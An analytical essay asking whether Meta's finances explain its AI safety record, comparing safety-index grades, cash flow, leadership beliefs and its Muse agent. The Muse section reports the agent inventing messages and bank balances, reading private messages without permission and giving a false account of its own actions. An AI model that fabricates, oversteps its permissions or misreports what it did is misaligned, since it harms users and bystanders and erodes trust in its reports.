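Meta also changed its risk reviews to release products faster. For years, specialists had examined new features for dangers to privacy and young users before launch. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. According to internal documents NPR had seen, Meta was considering automation even for sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.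 Former employees warned that engineers would be assessing the risks of their own products, while Meta judges them largely on how quickly they launch products.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated questions. This could be sensible if nine reviews in ten are routine, because software could handle those and leave specialists more time for the tenth. But a person or program first has to decide which products are low risk, and a chatbot that can flirt might be classed as routine if the questionnaire has no question about flirting. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its review organization and told staff that automation had reduced the need for them. If the specialists were spending their time on hard cases, as Meta had suggested, the cuts gave up some of the time that automation had freed for those cases.

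Automation saves both time and money, so its use alone doesn't show whether Meta was racing or needed to cut costs. But Meta was still buying back its shares when NPR published its report, so speed is the more believable motive.

Racing does not explain the scam ads, because Meta was already a leader in online advertising and its own staff thought that some rivals controlled fraud better. It is a better explanation for Meta's conduct on AI. Biedscheid recognized a similar problem when he declined to restrict endless scrolling and automatic video on Meta's apps alone, partly because this would have put Meta at a competitive disadvantage. If racing is the main cause, Meta is likely to test its models for longer when it is ahead, however much cash it has. If the main cause is financial need, a lead will probably make little difference to testing while money is short.

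### What Meta's leaders believe about AI

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Zuckerberg did not. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." Leaders who don't believe in a danger have no reason to spend money on preventing it, however much they have. This could be why Meta's first risk framework, published while LeCun was chief scientist, left out the loss of human control, which the second framework included.

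California's new safety law and the arrival of Alexandr Wang could explain the change equally well. It is also hard to know how much stated beliefs matter, since Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement and two years later his company reportedly gave testers days for work that used to take months. Disbelief in extinction risk can't explain the chatbot rules, because nobody has to believe in superintelligence to see the harm in a chatbot that flirts with a child, and Clegg and the safety staff saw it at once.

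If its leaders' beliefs explain Meta's safety record, the company should handle familiar harms well and speculative ones badly, and it should improve when they become more worried, even if its finances don't change. In 2024 its handling of these harms was closer to the opposite, since it tested Llama 3.1 for help with weapons but neglected the familiar danger of sexual talk with minors.

### Staff who go elsewhere

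People who worry about AI may prefer to work at a company with a reputation for caution, which would leave Meta with fewer employees who push for caution. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 64% of Meta's. The figures cover all kinds of staff, and people also leave for better pay or more interesting work. In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, saying they would continue to work on safety. They may have had more influence there because they were closer to the products, or less because their new managers had products to launch.

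Meta's treatment of critics could also discourage cautious people from joining or speaking up. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because her severance agreement barred her from disparaging Meta. The company called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior. In September, Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, told a Senate committee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta said the allegations relied on selectively leaked documents and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as youth safety since 2022. Neither dispute concerned AI models, and most public accounts of both come from people with a stake in the outcome.

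A lack of concerned staff is a poor explanation for Meta's chatbot decisions. Sinha and Davis objected in January 2024, and others asked for parental controls within weeks. Meta's files contain many warnings from people who did not have the authority to act on them.

A shortage of willing experts is a more plausible explanation for technical work on AI models. Few people are expert at testing a model for deception, and some of them might refuse to join Meta at any salary. A poor company would have trouble hiring them because it could not pay enough, and an investment would solve that problem. Meta could offer almost any salary, so if it still can't fill those jobs, the cause is something other than money. Meta does not publish how many safety researchers it tries to hire or how many turn it down. Those numbers would help show whether it can't find willing experts or isn't trying to hire them.

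## Meta compared with richer and poorer developers

Outside experts grade Meta's safety practices about the same as those of the average AI developer that relies on investors' money. They grade Google DeepMind clearly higher, though its parent company also earns most of its money from advertising. The source of a company's money therefore seems to matter little. The amount may matter more, because the developers with the smallest budgets get the lowest grades, but there are other possible reasons for that.

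### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, about two months after Meta launched Muse Spark. The institute's staff gathered facts on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Meta and four others answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance then reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about.

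| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | D- | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written rules for finding, measuring and treating risks | C- | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, safety research | F | D |
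| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | D+ | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of how models should behave, positions on regulation | D+ | B- |

The experts graded against a fixed standard, so one company's good grade did not lower another's. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight, so a full point in one domain changes a company's overall score by about 0.17.

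Meta's overall score has doubled since the first edition, but it started very low. In December 2024, Meta came last of six companies with 0.65, an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. It scored 1.06 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, published in July, and 1.10 in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, published in December. In July 2026, Meta scored 1.32, a D+, and rose from sixth of eight companies to fourth of nine.

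Meta rose to fourth because two competitors' scores fell. Elon Musk's xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65 and the Chinese start-up Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88, so Meta would have ranked fourth even with its December score. The institute has also changed its list of indicators several times, so small changes in score mean little.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grades rose in four domains. Reviewers praised its threat modeling and noted more internal and external testing. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added two indicators to that domain, one on serious incidents, and a reviewer mentioned Meta's sexual companion chatbots and the $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico. The lower grade may therefore reflect harm that earlier editions had not counted.

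### Profits compared with investors' money

We can sort the developers by who pays for their AI. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a large Chinese online retailer, can draw on the profits of an established business. Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral have relied on outside investors. Their average scores in July 2026 were:

profit-funded = (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) ÷ 3 = 1.40

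investor-funded = (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.65 + 0.33) ÷ 5 = 1.36

The difference between the two groups is only 0.04, while scores range from 0.87 to 2.01 among the profit-funded companies and from 0.33 to 2.66 among the investor-funded ones. Of the 56 ways to divide these eight companies into a group of three and a group of five, 53 give a bigger difference than dividing them by funding.

Two companies are hard to classify, and their placement can reverse the result. DeepSeek arguably belongs with the profit-funded companies because a Chinese hedge fund set it up and paid for its work. Its score of 0.47 would lower their average to 1.17. xAI raised billions from investors but has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls it SpaceXAI. If we moved xAI to the profit-funded group and left DeepSeek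 out, that group would average 1.21 and the investor-funded group 1.54.

The same calculation for earlier editions, without DeepSeek, puts the investor-funded companies ahead every time.

| Edition | Meta | Google DeepMind | Profit-funded average | Investor-funded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| July 2025 | 1.06 | 1.76 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| December 2025 | 1.10 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.82 |
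| July 2026 | 1.32 | 2.01 | 1.40 | 1.36 |

The investor-funded companies lost their lead in 2026 partly because the institute graded Mistral for the first time. Without Mistral, they would have averaged 1.62.

If money has only a modest effect on safety, these scores could not reveal it. A 10% improvement, which is typical of the studies of injuries, air accidents and pollution, would add 0.14 points to a score of 1.4. The scores are so scattered that detecting such a difference reliably would require several hundred companies in each group.

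A company that depends on investors can also be rich. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, so it was not short of cash when the experts graded it. The financial-pressure hypothesis fits the grades better if we sort the companies by budget. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and xAI all have many billions of dollars to spend, and they average 1.63. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have much less and average 0.56.

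This is the best evidence in the index that money helps, but a striking grouping is easy to find after seeing the scores. The three smaller companies also differ in ways other than money. Their models have mostly been less capable than the leaders', so they have had fewer dangers to test for. Two are Chinese and work under different rules, and the reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks.

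Among the six big spenders, extra wealth doesn't seem to improve safety further. Alphabet and Meta earn far more than Anthropic and OpenAI but have lower safety scores. Rose found something similar among airlines, where profits most clearly affected safety at small companies.

Alibaba and Z.ai make a better comparison because they answer to the same government. Alibaba, a large, profitable company, scored 0.87, and Z.ai, a start-up that has relied on investors' money, scored 0.88.

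Rich and poor developers also share some failings. None of the nine had run an experiment with people to measure uplift from the flagship model the institute examined. Meta's earlier experiments had been cheap, so neither it nor Google could blame a lack of money. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, which are funded by profits, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which have relied on investors' money, had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

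### Why Google scores higher

Google is the closest match for Meta. Both are very profitable, earn most of their money from advertising, and have founders who control most of the votes. But Google DeepMind has better grades than Meta in all six domains, and its overall score is 0.69 points higher, about 17 times the difference between the profit-funded and investor-funded groups. An early rating of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also gave Google DeepMind a higher score, 75% to Meta's 48%.

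Neither wealth nor dependence on advertising can easily explain a difference between two such similar companies.

Meta and Google DeepMind differ partly in who built them. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind as a research company years before Google bought it, and in 2023 Hassabis took the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than Meta's leaders did. The reviewers rated Google DeepMind above Meta on existential safety because of its safety research and its support for outside researchers, though they found no explicit safety strategy at any of the leading labs. They also noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed, which suggests that leaders' beliefs matter.

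Google and Meta also have different customers. Google rents out computing power and sells AI to other businesses, which may ask how a model was tested before they buy it. Meta had almost no such customers until 2026. This difference could help explain why one of Google's biggest leads over Meta is in information sharing.

The other big gap, in current harms, partly reflects how the institute compares the companies. The New Mexico verdict that counted against Meta concerned Facebook and Instagram, not its AI models. But even with Google's C in this domain, Meta's overall score would have risen only to about 1.54.

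Meta's open models may also lower its score. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which favors Google's closed models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a similar complaint from Mistral, which said the institute's approach penalizes open-source work and that businesses can add their own controls to Mistral's models. This objection is fair if those businesses do add them.

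Google's conduct has shortcomings. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release, and they found no formal audit of its safety work. They also saw a gap between Hassabis's public concern about AI and Google's behavior in politics. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That July, OpenAI took second place in the index from Google (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*), even though Google had more money and OpenAI was still raising funds.

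### What other ratings find

Google's lead over Meta disappears when graders look only at written promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frontier-risk frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta's first framework got 21% and Google DeepMind's got 20%. Meta earned the highest marks of the 12 for modeling how a disaster might happen, while Google wrote that it "may" do something more often than Meta did.

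Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, point out that another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. They say the ratings disagree because other graders also count things like safety research and reports on individual models. Google's advantage therefore seems to come from what it has done and published outside its framework.

Sorting the 12 companies by funding again produces only a small gap. Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver average 17%. The investor-funded companies, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the start-ups Magic and Cohere, average 20%. Their scores include the two highest of the 12, 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, and the lowest, 8% for Cohere. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with ties to the state, fits neither group and scored 24%.

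Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, more than twice Meta's score, if it copied the best rule any of its peers had published on each subject.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Stanford researchers and their colleagues (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from training data to whistleblower protection. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta went from the most open in 2023 to the least open in 2025. More than half of the indicators were new and some of the others were stricter, which probably lowered every company's score, but Google lost only 6 points and Anthropic 5.

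Aigazine lists the total scores, with Google at 41 and Meta at 31. This time the profit-funded companies come out slightly ahead.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Profit-funded: IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba | 46 |
| The same group without IBM | 34 |
| Investor-funded: Writer, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI | 42 |
| Selling mainly to businesses: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
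| The other nine companies | 29 |

The profit-funded companies lead only because of IBM, which scored 95. The type of customer a company serves makes a much bigger difference than its source of funding. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses, two giants and two start-ups, average more than twice the score of the rest. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, since industry-wide pressures can't explain such large differences.

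Ten of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks and built-in safeguards. Meta, which the researchers judged on Llama 4, met one. Google met three, and Anthropic and OpenAI met seven each.

### Why the scores could mislead

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they underrate companies that test carefully but say little and overrate companies that publish promises and break them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a report.

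This problem affects the current harms domain of the AI Safety Index less, because much of the evidence there comes from outside tests of the models. Converted to numbers, the letter grades in that domain average 1.47 for the profit-funded companies and 1.28 for the investor-funded ones. Adding DeepSeek to the profit-funded group makes the two averages equal. A newer tracker also rates how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. Both rich and poor companies publish open-weight models, so that result doesn't correspond neatly to wealth either.

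The Future of Life Institute also campaigns politically for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several of its graders share its concerns. It hopes its index will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If the graders weighted all the information-sharing indicators equally, those two would make up only a thirtieth of the total score.

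A more serious worry is that the graders may favor companies whose leaders talk about AI risk the way they do. Anthropic's leaders talk this way the most, and Anthropic has relied on investors. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the seven experts disagreed or what each emphasized.

The founders' motives are the hardest problem for any comparison of rich and poor developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and their new company needed investors. Their motives may therefore explain both why Anthropic needed outside money and why it scores well. Suppose that having such founders raises a company's score by 1.5 points, while needing investors' money lowers it by 0.5. The company would score one point more than a rich rival with ordinary founders, even though needing money had made it less careful. Comparing only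 their scores would suggest that depending on investors does no harm.

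## Meta compared with itself as its free cash flow fell

Meta's free cash flow halved in 2022, recovered in 2023, stayed high until late 2025 and disappeared in the spring of 2026. Its safety conduct did not track its cash flow. Meta made some of its worst decisions in its richest years and published its most detailed safety work in 2026, the year the cash flow disappeared. Comparing Meta with itself, unlike comparing it with another developer, keeps the founder and the advertising business the same. But the laws, the people running Meta's AI and the models had all changed by 2026, so money is only one possible cause of what Meta did that year.

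### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Meta's yearly revenue fell for the first time, while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality and data centers. Free cash flow dropped from $38.4 billion in 2021 to $18.4 billion. Of that $20 billion fall, $12.8 billion came from higher capital expenditure and $7.2 billion from lower operating cash flow. So perhaps a third of the fall came from a weaker business, whereas the 2026 fall came almost entirely from Meta's own spending. That makes 2022 the better test of how Meta behaves when it becomes poorer without choosing to.

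In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Meta laid off 11,000 people that November and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. CNBC found that the cuts included more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility. During these months Meta also told safety staff to limit their use of its computers, according to the leaked plan described earlier.

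This is the closest Meta's record comes to what the financial-pressure hypothesis predicts. But Meta still had money. Even at a generous estimate of $1 million a person, the Responsible Innovation team cost $24 million a year. Meta spent $6.6 billion buying back its own shares in the quarter when it disbanded the team. Microsoft, also very rich, laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

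Pressure from investors may have influenced the layoffs more than the amount of cash Meta had. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by at least 20%. Meta announced the first layoffs about two weeks later. Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore Gerstner, as he ignored complaints about AI spending in 2025, but in 2022 he did much of what Gerstner wanted. Investor pressure doesn't explain the end of the Responsible Innovation team as easily, because that came before the letter.

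Meta broke up a second group, the Responsible AI team, in November 2023. It had set up the team in 2019 to look for problems such as bias in its AI systems, and layoffs earlier in 2023 had already shrunk it. Most of the remaining members moved to the generative AI group, and others to the group that builds Meta's computing systems. Meta's free cash flow had recovered by then. It had just reported $13.6 billion for one quarter, up from $0.2 billion a year earlier. Competition better explains the timing, since ChatGPT had come out a year before and Meta was moving people of all kinds into generative AI to catch up.

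Some of Meta's safety work increased in those years. The company tested Llama 2 far more thoroughly in the summer of 2023 than it had the first LLaMA a few months before.

### Conduct and cash in three periods

| Period | Free cash flow | More careful | Less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Halved, then recovered to $43.0 billion a year | More than 350 people tested Llama 2 | Meta cut safety jobs and broke up two teams |
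| 2024 to 2025 | $52.1 billion, then $43.6 billion | Uplift experiments on Llama 3.1, first risk framework | Romantic chatbots for minors, no parental off switch, no published risk scores for Llama 4 |
| 2026 | $12.4 billion in the first quarter, then about zero | Pause on AI characters for teenagers, stricter framework, long safety reports, delay of the Muse agent | Models released before their full safety reports, private Muse chats exposed |

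Meta's most careful published experiments on an open-weight model date from 2024 and 2025, as do its worst known decisions about children. Meta had enough cash to act carefully in both areas. If money were the main influence on its conduct, it should have behaved best in those years.

Meta's record in 2026 looks better than it otherwise might because outsiders know less about that year. Staff objected to romantic chatbots in messages from early 2024, which New Mexico made public two years later. If Meta's executives overruled their safety staff in the summer of 2026, the public might not learn of it until 2028. Safety reports, however, appear within weeks, so any recent year will seem to have many reports and few scandals.

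Meta published its stricter framework and launched Muse Spark in the first days of April 2026, so it did most of that work over the winter, before its cash ran short. The evidence about scarcity therefore comes from what Meta did from April onward. It kept publishing reports on its models, and it released Muse Wonder in October before the full safety report, just as it had released Muse Spark in April. Its handling of new models did not visibly change for better or worse.

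It may also be too early to see a change in Meta's conduct. In the studies of airlines and workplace injuries, safety changed about a year after a company's finances did. If AI developers respond as slowly, the effects of a cash shortage that began in April 2026 would appear in 2027.

### The Muse agent

The most revealing product Meta launched as its free cash flow fell is an agent, also called Muse, released in September 2026. It can browse the web, manage email and calendars, and shop for its user. It is riskier than a chatbot because it reads private information and acts on it. Before the launch, The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* described "an extensive effort" to make the agent safe.

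Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed the agent for months. He also argued that companies have their own reasons to make AI safe, because people have to be willing to adopt it and because companies are liable for harm.

A delay of several months would be the largest sacrifice Meta is known to have made for AI safety, and Meta made it when its free cash flow was around zero. The financial-pressure hypothesis predicts that Meta would sacrifice less for safety when it had less cash. However, the evidence that safety was the reason for the delay comes mostly from Zuckerberg. Products are often late because they don't work, and safety is a more flattering explanation. The two reasons are hard to separate for an agent, because an agent that emails the wrong person is both unsafe and broken.

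The delay was also cheap in lost sales. Suppose half a million people would have paid $20 a month for the agent and Meta held it back for three months:

500,000 × $20 × 3 = $30 million

Meta's operations brought in that much about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Meta probably risked losing more if users settled on a rival's agent first. A company with negative free cash flow can still afford this kind of caution if its ordinary business is healthy.

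The delay did not prevent problems. Soon after the launch, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reported a complaint that the agent had also given a false account of what it was doing. In October, according to *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026), researchers read 6,800 conversations that users had shared, some containing internal company documents. Meta then suspended the sharing feature.

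The most alarming reports came from Meta's own staff. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal posts from employees who had received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it also sent him two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with it and feared it was sending him somebody else's information. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not remember giving Muse access to other apps.

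These incidents seem to have different causes. A member of Meta's superintelligence lab told colleagues that Muse was probably inventing the stray messages because of built-in prompts designed to engage people between sessions. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation,'*, reports that Muse did make them up. If so, the bank balances were false and nobody's account leaked. The Signal reminder concerned a real message. One employee found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta's spokesperson said that Android users must opt in before any app can do this. Those accounts conflict, unless the employee had a different version of the app.

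That is possible, since Meta also said that employees use versions the public doesn't have and their complaints help it build privacy safeguards. This is a reasonable defense of testing products on staff, but a weaker one of an app Meta had already released to the public. Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents, according to Constantin's *'An extreme privacy violation'* (2026), but gave no rate. Even a low rate would affect many people. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* gives an estimate of 11.2 million accounts. If one account in 10,000 received such a message, that would be about 1,100 people.

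On November 23 Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, announced that he was leading an investigation by several states. *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (Singh, 2026) reports that Knudsen demanded every document on how Meta uses data from Muse, whether minors use it, and whether it builds a profile "for every person in the user's life." Meta has 30 days to respond. The demand is not a finding against the company, since such demands come before any decision to sue.

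Lack of money poorly explains these failures. Leaving a permission switched off costs almost nothing, and the invented messages apparently came from an attempt to keep people using the product. Meta had also made a similar mistake when it was rich. In June 2025, journalists found people publishing private conversations on a public feed in the Meta AI app, apparently without realizing it.

The agent is also a test of Zuckerberg's argument, and the results are mixed. Customers notice a stray bank balance at once, so Meta had a strong commercial reason to prevent one, and its desire for people to adopt the agent may well have led it to test for longer. But the same desire led to the prompts that apparently caused the trouble. The early complaints didn't keep people away, since Reuters counted more than 10 million downloads in about two months. Other businesses have been harder to win over. Ma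 notes that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site and that JPMorgan Chase won't let AI agents into customers' accounts, though both companies have reasons to keep out even a safe agent.

Wanting people to adopt Muse gives Meta little reason to protect those who never chose to use it. A user's sister has no say in whether Muse reads her messages, and a person it may have profiled had no say in that either. Only liability could give Meta a reason to protect them. Meta can afford the damages, but the victims would first have to prove what happened.

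### The agreement with the attorneys general

Liability had already become expensive for Meta by the time Muse came out. On August 18, 2026, a federal trial began in California over claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to young people and misled the public about the dangers. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that four states were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with them and most other states. The California Attorney General counted 51 attorneys general in the agreement, while Meta counted 52 because it included Texas. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge approved the deal the same day and that Meta has six months to make the changes.

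Meta (2026) put the settlement's total at about $18 billion over ten years, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) put it at up to $17 billion. By Meta's figures, it owes about $12.7 billion regardless of what other companies do. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and each pays about $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's extra payment depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's.

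Meta nevertheless recorded a charge of only about $10 billion. It probably counted just the money it is sure to owe, and reduced that because a payment due in ten years costs less than one due today. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal yearly installments and we assume 5% interest, then:

yearly payment = $12.7 billion ÷ 10 = $1.27 billion

value today ≈ $1.27 billion × 7.72 ≈ $9.8 billion

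The settlement charge cut Meta's profit by almost $10 billion in one quarter, but the company will pay only about $1.3 billion a year, roughly what its operations brought in every four days in 2025. The settlement therefore did little to cause the cash shortage of 2026.

Meta accepted limits on how much young people use its products. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit across both apps and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed that its algorithms do not personalize. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years.

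Meta's obligations become stricter if its rivals join. The daily limit would fall to one hour per app, the nighttime block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta would have to keep both for ten years instead of five. That fits the racing explanation well, because Meta agreed to give up more of its users' time, and more money, if its competitors did too. A less generous explanation could also be true. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that Meta's appeal to the other companies was all about market share.

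AI chatbots are largely missing from the agreement. Neither Meta nor California lists any rule for them among the terms, and the time limits apply only to Facebook and Instagram, not to Meta's separate AI apps. Raúl Torrez, whose state, New Mexico, did not take part, told Gioino he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, like the one his state won in court. He was already drafting a state law on chatbots. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who did sign, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

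Chatbots are more useful as evidence because the agreement omits them. From early 2027, Meta's limits on teenagers' use of Instagram will show only that it obeys a court. But under this agreement, Meta could let teenagers use its AI characters again at any time. If Meta is short of money and no court is forcing it to act, but it still keeps teenagers out or brings the characters back with strong protections, that would count against the idea that having less money makes it careless.

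### Other explanations for 2026

Falling free cash flow did not obviously make Meta's conduct worse in 2026, but it may still have had an effect. If it made Meta somewhat less careful while new laws made it much more careful, outsiders would see an improvement and might wrongly conclude that money doesn't matter. California's SB 53 took effect in January, juries and judges ruled against Meta from March onward, Alexandr Wang's lab released its first big model in April, and the models became capable enough to need more testing. The order of events is the best available way to separate these causes.

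| Explanation | Order of events that would favor it | Events so far |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage of cash weakens safety | Testing shrinks some months after cash does, and recovers when cash recovers | No visible cut, but only eight months have passed |
| New laws improve it | Changes come at legal deadlines and go no further than the law requires | Meta replaced its framework three months after SB 53 took effect |
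| Lawsuits improve it | Changes follow court cases and help mainly the groups that sued | True of most protections for teenagers |
| New managers improve it | Changes begin soon after the managers arrive, before any deadline, and fade if they leave | Published testing grew with the new lab's first big model |
| More capable models require more testing | Testing grows with every stronger model, whoever is in charge | True of Muse Spark but not of Llama 4 |

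Llama 4 is the main evidence against the last explanation, capability, because it was newer and more capable than Llama 3.1, yet Meta published much less about its risks. Something else must have changed between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. Both the law and Meta's management changed in that time, and their effects are hard to separate because Wang arrived in mid-2025, only about half a year before SB 53 took effect.

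Google offers a partial check, because it faced the same Californian law and was also building stronger models. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's score in the AI Safety Index rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while Google DeepMind's slipped from 2.08 to 2.01:

Meta's change − Google's change = 0.22 − (−0.07) = 0.29

If the law or stronger models had caused Meta's whole improvement, Google should have improved as well. This suggests that something particular to Meta caused at least part of it, such as its new managers, its lawsuits or its very low starting point. The evidence is weak because such small changes in score mean little and the graders stopped collecting evidence after Meta's cash had been short for only two months. Google had also signed the European code of practice that Meta refused to sign, so it may have had less room to improve.

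The delay of the Muse agent is harder to attribute to the law, because neither SB 53 nor the agreement with the attorneys general required Meta to wait. New managers, fear of lawsuits or a wish to protect the launch could have caused it. Internal messages from the summer of 2026 would show which, especially if they recorded who asked for more time and what the testers had found.

The planned share sale may show whether a shortage of cash has limited Meta's safety work. Meta could receive the $25 billion from the first part of the sale as late as November 2027, which would ease the shortage without changing the law or Meta's managers. If Meta then starts giving testers more time and publishing full safety reports before its releases, the shortage was probably holding it back. If it makes those changes while cash is still short, or still hasn't made them a year after the money arrives, its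 managers or the law are the more likely explanation.
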